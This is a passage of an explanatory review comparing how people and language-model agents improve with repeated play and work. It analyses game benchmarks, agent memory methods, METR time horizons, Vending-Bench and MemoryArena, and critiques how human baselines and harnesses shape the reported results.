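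The tests with parts of the memory removed are more informative. On *Zork1*, the language model Qwen2.5-14B averaged 9.0 points without the memory system and 39.7 with all of it. It averaged 26.6 with only the list of working commands, 25.6 with only the lessons, and 11.0 with only the map. The full system's average covers the last three episodes and the basic model's covers all ten, so the comparison is fair only if the basic model didn't improve. These results suggest that the commands and lessons helped the agent, but not that people rely on the same kinds of memory.

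Better evidence would come from changing the learning conditions and checking whether people and agents respond the same way. Tsividis and colleagues ran the human part of such an experiment with *Frostbite*. The table shows average scores in the first episode.

| Condition | Average first score |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 356 |
| Blurred objects, so that players can't tell a bird from a fish | 417 |
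| After watching another player for 86 seconds | 1,144 |
| After reading the game's manual | 1,848 |

Blurring made no significant difference, but both the recording and the manual helped a great deal. Because the manual helped people who had not watched anyone play, Tsividis and colleagues suggest that people build a mental model of how the game works rather than simply copying successful moves.

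An evaluator could give an agent the same manual, recording and blurred images that people received. If the agent's scores changed in the same pattern as people's, that would be stronger evidence of a similar process than a similar curve. It wouldn't be conclusive, since an agent could benefit from a manual by following it line by line. The experiment would also need more than one game, because hiding what the objects were slowed people down in Dubey and colleagues' platform game but had no clear effect in *Frostbite*.

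## Experiments in which people and agents replay the same games

Four studies published in 2025 and 2026 had people and language-model agents play the same games repeatedly. Two concluded that people learn faster or more steadily than agents. One found that people and agents needed about the same number of moves to win a new level for the first time. The largest concluded that the best people still outscore every agent, but in its data most of the agents scored well above the average person.

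### Twenty games with invented rules

Researchers at the National University of Singapore released *Learn2Play Bench* in October 2026. They wrote 20 text-based games with unfamiliar rules. In SYNERGYCORP, for example, objects on a boss's desk are clues to which actions lead to promotion. In GRAPEVINE, the player chooses up to three starting points in a network of 20 and watches how far the effect spreads.

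Fifteen games last five episodes each, and five harder games last ten. Each harder game counts three times as much, so each group contributes half of the total. Ten of the twenty games are identical in every episode, while the other ten change their visible details but keep their rules.

Scores are percentages of a reference score. The researchers established the best possible score for 14 games but relied on partial proofs or estimates for the other six, so a score of 100 doesn't always mean perfect play.

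Each agent completed three separate runs of every game. Its peak score is the average of the highest scores from its three runs, so runs with peaks of 40, 60 and 80 give a peak score of 60. The average score covers every episode, and the gain is the average over late episodes minus the average over early episodes.

The table shows eleven models in the OpenCode harness, which let them keep files, run programs and refer to earlier episodes in the same run. Only the last row includes all the human players.

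| Player | Peak score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
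| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and average of the eleven models, while Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. The 3.9-point gap between Opus 5.5's peak and Astra's could be due to chance, because Astra's results varied a lot between runs.

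### Which kind of memory worked best

The researchers also tested six ways of handling memory with three of the models. The table gives the peak score and, in brackets, the gain. OpenCode is included for comparison.

| Memory | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 68.5 (+17.1) | 74.5 (+21.3) | 34.0 (+9.2) |
| Full transcripts (MEMORY) | 63.3 (+16.9) | 60.9 (+11.4) | 48.7 (+5.9) |
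| EvoTest | 62.4 (+1.8) | 66.1 (+9.4) | 47.5 (+7.4) |
| Reflexion | 61.6 (+14.8) | 64.8 (+11.6) | 53.5 (+3.6) |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 (+8.3) | 60.2 (+12.3) | 51.9 (−0.4) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 (+4.8) | 50.7 (+0.7) | 47.0 (−2.9) |
| None between episodes (NAIVE) | 54.7 (+0.3) | 53.4 (−5.1) | 48.7 (−0.1) |

The researchers emphasise that full transcripts can support better learning than summaries. That holds for Kimi K3, although the top few peak scores are too close to rank with confidence. But with Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion reached higher peaks than full transcripts. Averaged over the three models, Reflexion had the highest peak (60.0) and full transcripts had the largest gain (11.4). Agent Workflow Memory was last or close to last with every model.

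With Kimi K3 and Opus 5, OpenCode beat all six methods, which the researchers attribute to the freedom it gives the model during an episode. But with GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode had the lowest peak by a wide margin, below even the agent with no memory. A flexible harness may help only models capable enough to use it.

With Opus 5, the agent without memory scored 5.1 points lower in late episodes than in early ones. Forgetting can't explain the drop because this agent kept nothing between episodes, so chance or a harder version of a game can move this measure by about 5 points. Gains of a few points elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence of learning.

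Memory between episodes mattered much more in some games than in others. In LOST AND FOUND, Opus 5's peak score averaged 94.5 without memory, compared with 91.3 for the best human player. In GRAPEVINE, where each episode allows only one release, Opus 5 without memory scored 12.5 in every episode of every run. With full transcripts, its peak score averaged 70.8.

The other two models did better at GRAPEVINE without memory. Kimi K3 reached 54.2 without memory and 31.2 with transcripts, and GPT-5 Mini reached 58.3 without memory and 39.6 with transcripts. An agent that sees its old choices may settle on a mediocre one instead of trying others and finding a good one by chance.

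### The same model in a different harness

Two models also played in their developers' own harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers turned off features that could carry information between runs but kept earlier episodes available within a run.

| Model and harness | Peak score | Average score | Gain | Estimated cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | $2.57 |
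| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 | $0.14 |

Sol ranked eighth of eleven by peak score in OpenCode, but when run in Codex it matched Opus 5 in OpenCode. Much of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 in OpenCode therefore depends on the harness, and a reader who saw only those results would overestimate how much better Opus 5 learns these games.

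The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that models do better in these harnesses because their developers trained them there and adapted the harnesses to them. The harnesses also differ in several ways, including how they shorten a long history, so the results don't isolate the effect of memory.

### New versions of the same game

To check whether agents had learned the rules or memorised the answers, the researchers made a control for the ten games that normally change between episodes. In the control, one version of each game repeated for ten episodes. They compared the learning slopes, in points per episode, between the control and the normal games.

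| Agent | Same version every time | New version every time |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode (nine games) | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
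| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game stayed the same but was among the slowest when it changed. A test that used only fixed games would have made it look like the best learner of the group. Differences of less than a point may be noise, because slopes on these games varied by about one to two points between runs.

The SYNERGYCORP records show one way this happens. In the tenth episode, three agents each had 30 actions with the same new set of bosses. Opus 5 had learned which desk objects went with which preferences, so it often chose an effective action immediately. It scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

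Knowing the rules did not always lead to a good score. In HAUNTED INN, the player assigns guests to rooms while avoiding hidden taboos. In one episode, Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but filled the rooms so that no safe one was left for a later guest. In the next episode, it kept rooms in reserve. An evaluator who looked only at the first episode's score might conclude that Opus 5 hadn't learned the taboos.

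People also played the changing games, but none of them played the fixed-version control. The study therefore can't show whether people carry rules over to new details better than agents do.

### The best person and the average person

Each game had 21 to 30 human players, all college students. They used the same interface as the agents but could not use AI tools or write code. They were paid to take part, and the highest scorers received extra rewards.

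The study's main result is that the best human players reached a higher peak than any agent, 84.3 compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. The researchers chose the best player separately for each game after seeing the results, so the 84.3 combines results from different players, and possibly no single student came close to it across all 20 games. The average participant's peak was 43.6, and ten of the eleven models in OpenCode beat that.

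The best of 25 people will usually score far above average, even in an otherwise typical group. If peak scores in a game follow a bell curve, about 97.3% of people score less than 1.92 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all 25 do so is 0.973²⁵, or about 50%, so the best person scores above that point in about half of such groups. On average, the best of 25 scores 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. For groups of 21 to 30 people, this average ranges from 1.89 to 2.04.

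The human results roughly fit this pattern. The gap between 43.6 and 84.3 implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. A bell curve with that spread predicts average peaks of 76 for the best three of 25 people and 71 for the best five. The actual averages were 79.1 and 75.1.

The headline result therefore depends on how many students took part. With ten per game, the same calculation gives an expected best score of about 75, which is below the peak scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. The conclusion would then have reversed, even if people and agents learned just as well as they did.

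Averaging more agent runs makes the result more precise but doesn't push it upwards. In GEMFORGE, Opus 5 in OpenCode averaged a peak of 32.1 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 21.1. If the researchers had made 25 runs and kept only the best, it would have scored about 74, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The best student scored 99.9, so that person would probably still have won, but by much less than the published figures suggest. The estimate of 74 is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs.

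Comparing the peak episode from each run adds another selection effect. In a five-episode game, an agent's peak is the best of five episodes, averaged over three runs. The top student's peak is the best of about 125 episodes, five for each of 25 people. If an exceptional result has a 2% chance of occurring in any episode, it has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in five episodes and a 92% chance in 125.

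A high peak score may also have little to do with learning between episodes. The best players at PRIMORDIALSOUP and HAUNTED INN both scored 100 in their first episode. Across all episodes, the selected players averaged 53.5, lower than three of the models in OpenCode. But their scores had the steepest slope of any group, at 7.33 points per episode compared with 6.59 for Opus 5 in Claude Code.

The best-player figure shows what a person can achieve within five or ten episodes. For typical learners, it makes more sense to compare the average participant with the average agent run. On that basis, even agents without memory between episodes reached higher peaks than people, at 48.7 to 54.7 for the three models tested against 43.6. Their average scores were much closer to the human average, at 30.5 to 36.6 against 31.2. The no-memory agents had no positive gain beyond chance, whereas people gained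 10.4 points. People were learning, but many started from a low level and had only a few episodes.

The average participant's score may understate what people can do under good conditions. The researchers break ties in favor of players with at least two scored episodes, which suggests that some students completed very few. Those students would have had fewer chances to reach a high peak score. The OpenCode agents could also write code, which the students could not do. In MODEL AUDITOR, where the player has to predict a machine's outputs, Opus 5 wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and scored 100 in its fourth and fifth episodes.

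Effort may also have mattered. Over the five episodes of MODEL AUDITOR, one of the two best human players tested the machine 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 times, and the other tested it 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0 times. The researchers can't tell whether the players tested less because they were bored, frustrated or confident that they had found the answer.

### Do people explore more?

The researchers suggest that people did well because they tried more varied strategies. They compared the three best players in each fixed game with Opus 5 agents using the six memory methods. The similarity of two consecutive episodes was

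2M ÷ (length of first episode + length of second episode),

where M is the number of actions in matching stretches. It averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for agents (52 of 238).

The agents sometimes stop exploring too early. After one failed combination in GEMFORGE, an Opus 5 agent wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan that scored 426 out of a possible 791.

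But the comparison favours people in two ways. The researchers chose these people for their high peak performance, so records with new personal bests were more likely to be included. And one of the six agent types had no memory between episodes, so it couldn't deliberately try something different after a setback. The difference in recoveries is also uncertain. Even if all the cases were independent, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, larger than the 11-point gap.

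### Three board games

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, measured whether players choose better moves as they gain experience, even if they still lose. Each of their three games has a tempting but short-sighted move:

- In Four in a Row, beginners extend or block the most obvious line and miss threats that take several moves to develop.
- In a six-by-six version of Othello, they flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few legal moves later.
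- In CircleCat, they place a wall next to the cat they are trying to trap, when a wall further away might close several exits.

For each position, a program assigns a value V to every legal move. The researchers convert these values into shares that add up to 1:

P(move) = e^(V(move) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(V(other move) ÷ τ),

where the sum covers all legal moves, including the one in question, and τ controls how strongly the best moves dominate. The player's score for a turn is P(chosen move) − P(greedy move). If three moves are worth 0, 1 and 2, and τ is 1, their shares are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A player who picks the best move when the greedy one is worst scores 0.58. Choosing the greedy move scores 0.

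A second measure is how often the player chooses a better move in positions where the greedy move is clearly bad.

After removing incomplete and invalid sessions, the researchers analysed data from 32 people, who played 709 games in total. Twelve people played Four in a Row, 11 played Othello and 9 played CircleCat. All reported no recent experience of their game and completed at least 11 games.

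Most people's moves improved between their first three games and their last three. In Four in a Row, all 12 people agreed more often with a program that calculates the best move. If nobody had been learning, the chance of all 12 improving would have been about 1 in 4,096. In Othello, 10 of 11 made better decisions in critical positions, though only 7 of 11 got better at preserving their own options while limiting their opponent's. In CircleCat, all 9 got better at lengthening the cat's escape route.

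The agents used four memory methods: EvoTest, ReasoningBank, CEL (which writes down rules and a playbook) and EvolveR. Their moves sometimes improved, but the gains tended to disappear. The paper doesn't name the language model used with any of these methods, so its results can't be attributed to a particular model or generation. It also gives the number of episodes as 128 in one place and 75 in another.

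Notes often failed to change what the agents did. One CEL agent had written that it should seal exits shared by several escape routes. In episode 50, the cat escaped through a cell at the top of the board. The agent added to its notes, but the cat escaped through the same cell in episode 51. In Othello, a ReasoningBank agent lost 12 to 24 and then 11 to 25, and it ran out of legal moves on the same two turns in both games.

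Other failures had little to do with memory. In Four in a Row, a CEL agent wrongly announced that a move would win, because it had misjudged where the piece would land or whether it would complete a line. An agent that could check its moves with a program might have avoided this mistake, so the harness may again have made the model look less able than it is.

People may look steadier than agents partly because of how the researchers drew the curves. The human line is the median of 9 to 12 people, which smooths out individual ups and downs, while each agent line appears to come from a single run. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that individual human curves also varied a lot, and that some people seemed distracted.

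Better moves did not bring many more wins. The median person won none of their first ten games of Four in a Row and one of their last ten. In the other two games, the median didn't change, and the agents almost never won. However, some people may have played only 11 games. Their first ten and last ten would then share nine games, so their wins could increase by at most one.

### Video games played in a brain scanner

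*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 32 people who had played simple video games during brain scans for an earlier study. Objects appeared as coloured squares with abstract symbols, so players had to discover which ones were enemies, keys or doors. Each person played six games with nine levels each. They played each level for 60 seconds, restarting it whenever they won or lost, and then moved on regardless of how well they had done.

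The researchers tested eight models: five sizes of Qwen 3.5, plus DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The models received text descriptions of the board and some general hints about how such games work. They could see the whole history, including their own earlier reasoning. A model had to win twice in a row to move to the next level.

People had not played under that rule, so the researchers trimmed their records to match it. They removed any episodes a person played on a level after winning it twice in a row. If a person never won a level twice in a row, they ignored that person's play on later levels. But people had only 60 seconds to get the two wins, while the models had a limit on total moves and no time limit, so some people who failed a level might have passed it with more time.

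On levels they solved, people and models needed similar numbers of moves to win for the first time. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to the human distribution. Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning were much further from it because they needed far more experience.

These figures leave out levels that a player never solved, so a model that solves the easy levels quickly and fails the hard ones can look fast on average. The time limit also removed the slowest human discoveries. People and models could therefore take similar times to reach a first win without being equally likely to work out a level.

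The paper gives two sets of success rates, which rank people and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, differently. In the first, people solved 75% of levels and V3.2 solved 65%. This favours people, who reached every level, while a model that got stuck automatically failed all the later ones. In the second, V3.2 solved 87% and people solved 76%. This set seems to include only the levels a model reached, which leaves out the later ones that it might have found hardest.

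Once they had won a level, people won it again in a median of 32 moves, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including unnecessary detours they had identified in their reasoning, such as going to a door before fetching the key. Larger Qwen models did this less, and DeepSeek models hardly did it at all. Every model still needed more moves than people, so repeating routes can't fully explain the gap.

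Most of the models did much worse without reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from solving 65% of levels to 18%, and the largest Qwen model fell from 55% to 19%. But the researchers switched reasoning off entirely instead of letting the models reason and then deleting it, so the result combines the effects of thinking less and remembering less. OpenAI's test on ARC-AGI-3 avoided this by letting the model reason on every turn in both conditions.

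Botos and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity much better than the reinforcement-learning agents' activity did. This isn't evidence that the models learn as people do, because in this test they only observed recorded human games, and cutting the history available to them to a tenth of its length made little difference. The researchers interpret the match as a similarity in how people and models represent the current state of the game, not in how they learn or plan.

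The study covers seven different games. The total in the main text is twelve because five games are counted twice, once for each of the two groups of people who played them. According to one appendix, the analyses used only four games.

### Twenty Questions in 2025

An earlier study shows that results depend heavily on the date and the type of memory. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, asked eight students to play 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, with every answer drawn from the same 157 words. A player who halves the list with each question can identify any word in about eight questions, so learning to divide the list well is much of the skill.

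The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024. Each carried a short written strategy from one game to the next instead of transcripts of earlier games. The strategies averaged 243 tokens in the first part of the study. In a pilot test, full transcripts cost more and worked less well.

Over 20 rounds, all eight students had higher cumulative scores than Claude, the best of the models. Claude gained most from experience in the first five rounds, GPT-4o improved only slightly, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse after the fifth round. GPT-4o scored 0.242 with no strategy, 0.256 with its own, and 0.271 with one written by a person. Claude did slightly worse with the human-written strategy than with none, so better notes alone would not have brought every model up to the students' level.

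The study provides good evidence that the eight students learned faster than the three models did using those notes, but little evidence about agents from 2026 that can search their full history and write programs.

### Why the conclusions differ

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Human result used | Memory of the main agents | Measure | Main finding |
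|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learn2Play Bench* | Best player in each game, with the average in an appendix | Session history, files and programs | Score | Best people ahead of agents, average person behind most |
| Guo and colleagues | Median of 9 to 12 people | Notes, lessons and rewritten prompts | Quality of moves | People improve more steadily |
| Botos and colleagues | All 32 people, with trimmed records | Full history with reasoning | Moves needed to win | Similar first wins, slower repeat wins by models |
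| Wang and colleagues | All eight people | Short written strategy | Cumulative score | People learn faster |

Differences in agents' memory could explain much of the disagreement about whether they learn reliably. The first two studies both include EvoTest and ReasoningBank. In *Learn2Play Bench*, these two methods' gains ranged from −0.4 to 12.3 points, depending on the model, while ten of the eleven models in OpenCode gained more than 10. Guo and colleagues' finding of unstable progress is therefore not so surprising for the two methods, but it would be a mistake to assume that it also applies to agents with files and code.

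The games also require different skills. Othello and Four in a Row have known rules, and experience helps a player judge positions better. In the invented games, a single discovery can raise the score immediately, and a precise record of earlier results is especially valuable. An agent could be good at finding hidden rules but poor at improving its judgement through practice.

The choice of which people to compare with agents matters most for claims about which group performs better. *Learn2Play Bench* would have reported that most agents beat people if its headline result had used the average participant. Guo and colleagues would presumably have reported even stronger human results by using the best person in each game.

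The studies agree on some points. Ordinary people improved with practice in all the studies that reported their progress, even when their scores stayed low. Several kinds of agent kept repeating a familiar approach, such as a gem recipe, a detour to a locked door or a late attempt to block the cat, when a better one was available. The DeepSeek models in the scanner games were a clear exception.

Models differ too much to treat "AI" as one competitor. With the same harness and games, peak scores ranged from 34.0 for GPT-5 Mini to 80.1 for Opus 5.5. A newer model could fall outside that range, and a different harness could change a model's score, as happened with Sol.

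## Work tasks: experienced staff, newcomers and agents that start afresh

An experienced worker's advantage often comes from knowing the code, the client or the firm. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years knows where a fault is likely to be, which repairs have already failed and whom to ask. A skilled newcomer has to learn all of this, and so does an agent whose harness saves nothing between jobs.

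The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks compares them with newcomers. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, explains how the measure works in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete about half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The calculation has three steps:

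1. People attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. For some tasks, an expert's estimate replaces a measured time.
2. The agent attempts each task in six independent runs.
3. An S-shaped curve, fitted to the results, gives the agent's chance of success for any human time.

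One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An invented agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the length of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean an even chance on every task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated sampling would have helped only with the last group.

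METR doesn't count a series of separate jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system can be a long task because understanding each repair requires knowing the earlier ones. An agent therefore needs to remember what it has done within a task, but the time horizon doesn't measure any improvement from one job to the next.

### Contractors and maintainers

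The people whose times set the scale had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, but they had not worked on the particular project before. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

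The study that introduced the time horizon in March 2025 compared the maintainers of an organisation's internal code repository with outside contractors. The researchers timed both groups on the same five recent issues (reported faults or requested changes) from the repository, and had three agents attempt them as well. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

Both groups worked on the same issues, so the gap can't come from differences between tasks. But five issues from one repository are a small sample, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers or already had their tools set up.

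The gap affects how people read a time horizon. If it applied to all tasks, an agent with a horizon of 40 contractor hours could do what a maintainer does in 2.2 to 8 hours. But the gap probably varies. It might shrink on a job that lasts several weeks, because a newcomer has to learn the layout of the code only once. It could also grow if long jobs depend more on old decisions that nobody wrote down.

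### An employee who gets faster

Suppose an employee needs 10 hours for the first job of a certain kind and 4 hours for the twentieth. An agent that starts afresh needs 5 hours every time, and both do the work equally well. Suppose also that with each job the employee loses a quarter of the remaining excess over 4 hours. The time for job number n is then

4 + 6 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹ hours.

| Job (invented numbers) | Employee's time (hours) | Agent's time (hours) | Employee's total so far | Agent's total so far |
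|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 5 | 18.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5 | 32.4 | 20 |
| 7 | 5.1 | 5 | 48.8 | 35 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 5 | 53.6 | 40 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5 | 103.9 | 100 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 5 | 120.0 | 120 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 5 | 184.0 | 200 |

The employee is slower than the agent on each of the first seven jobs and faster from the eighth onwards. Because of the slow start, the employee's total time matches the agent's only after 24 jobs. That takes eight weeks at three jobs a week, or eight years at three jobs a year. An employee who leaves after ten jobs has spent about 63 hours on work that the agent would have done in 50.

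A test with a single job does not show any of this. An evaluator who recruits newcomers finds that the agent is twice as fast, while an evaluator who times the firm's experienced staff finds that people need 20% less time than the agent. Both measurements are correct, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other group gives the opposite result. Comparing costs in money instead of hours could move the crossover or remove it.

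The example also assumes that the agent learns nothing. If notes cut the agent's time to 3.5 hours from the second job onwards, the employee would never catch up. An evaluation that deleted the notes between jobs would miss this improvement.

### The latest estimates

Time horizons have grown so quickly that the human measurements behind them no longer cover them well. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

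In November, METR published new results with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which depend on whom the estimator imagines doing the work. The difference between a newcomer and a maintainer could be larger than the difference between two generations of models.

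*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that tested how much errors in the human times matter. Taking into account people who failed, whom the original method ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical spread between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

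If maintainers were ten times as fast as contractors on every task, measuring in maintainer hours would divide every horizon by ten and leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change only if the maintainers' advantage varied with task length. ErnestScribbler raises a similar worry, which he could not test, that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

How long a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

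### How the time allowed changed the winner

People and agents can also swap rank within a single job, as they did on RE-Bench, an older benchmark released in 2024 with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. For comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

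The change between two and eight hours is evidence that people made better use of a longer session, since each expert could build on the morning's work in the afternoon. The 32-hour result is different because no expert worked that long. It is the best of several separate attempts, so part of the human gain came from having several people to choose from. The agents also spent their longer budgets on several short attempts, with no memory between them.

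The agents of 2024 are a poor guide to current ones, which can complete far longer tasks, but the same kind of reversal has appeared with newer models. In the programming contest that Mang and colleagues studied, leading contestants started slowly but eventually passed two agents from 2026.

Some evaluators now measure how much agents help people instead of comparing the two. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The pilot compares two assistants, so it can't show whether the people or the models would have done better alone.

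### A business with one human player

Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs released in 2025, tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending-machine business for months. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and forgetting a delivery can cost it money weeks later. It sees only the most recent part of its history but can save notes.

The human baseline for the original Vending-Bench was one person, who played once for about five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. A single human run can't show how much people vary, or how the same person would have managed a second business after learning from the first, which is where an experienced manager's advantage would appear. The successor, Vending-Bench 2, replaced the human baseline at launch with its designers' estimate of what a good strategy could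 earn.

### Jobs that depend on earlier jobs

In most benchmarks, an agent can complete the tenth task without having seen the first nine. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, built 701 tasks in which it usually can't. Each task is a chain of about seven parts on average. Each part takes place in a separate session, and the later ones leave out information that the agent had to learn earlier. The chains cover four kinds of work:

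- In shopping, the agent buys six products that have to be compatible. After it has bought a television, for example, a later session may offer several stands, some of them too small.
- In travel planning, the agent starts with one person's itinerary, and between five and eight others join the trip one at a time. One of them might want a hotel rated at least two levels above Rebecca's, so the agent has to know where Rebecca is staying.
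- In web search, each session adds a condition that the answer has to meet. The researchers removed questions that an agent could answer in one go.
- In formal reasoning, the agent works through the intermediate results of a research paper in mathematics or physics, in order.

These chains need different kinds of memory. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), a paper on one of several commercial memory systems, distinguishes reusing a method in formal reasoning from recalling the exact product details needed for shopping. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

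Chen and Paracha (2026) compared several memory systems on the benchmark, including their own, Leto. The table shows the share of chains completed in full, except in search, where it shows the share of final questions answered correctly. Letta lets the model manage its own memory, as MemGPT does. Leto keeps every conversation, indexes it by individual facts and gives the agent a summary of where the task stands. The agent with the full history used GPT-5-mini, a small model.

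| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 10.6% |
| Full history | 0.7% | 0% | 3.2% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 14.8% |
| Letta | 0.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| Leto | 0% | 0.4% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.3% |

Leto's lead over Letta is too small to be meaningful. The average weights each column equally, and physics has only 20 chains, so completing one more physics chain would have raised either system's average by one point.

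The near-zero results in shopping are partly due to the length of the chains. The agent with the full history scored about 54% for progress. If it had a 54% chance of getting each purchase right, independently of the others, it would complete all six only 2.5% of the time. A person who got 90% of purchases right would complete 53% of the chains. Without a human baseline, readers can't tell how much of a low score is due to poor memory and how much to a strict scoring rule.

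Gains at different points in the chain are more informative. Leto's agent did 1.3 percentage points better than an agent without memory on the first purchase and 7.3 points better on the sixth. In search, the gain rose from zero on the first question to about 14 points on the eighth. Memory should make no difference at the first step, when there is nothing to remember yet, so the 1.3-point gain there suggests how much chance alone can contribute.

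Memory also did some harm. With the full history, the agent got 9.7% of the purchases wrong that it had got right without memory, though it got 17.9% right that it had got wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance.

Travel planning was too hard for any memory system to make much difference. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found the same with the small open model Qwen3-8B, which scored between 2.6% and 4.0% with every method, even when partly correct plans earned credit. A stronger model might show which methods work. Researchers have used different models and test procedures, as *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* points out, so scores from different papers are hard to combine.

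### A sequence of repairs to one codebase

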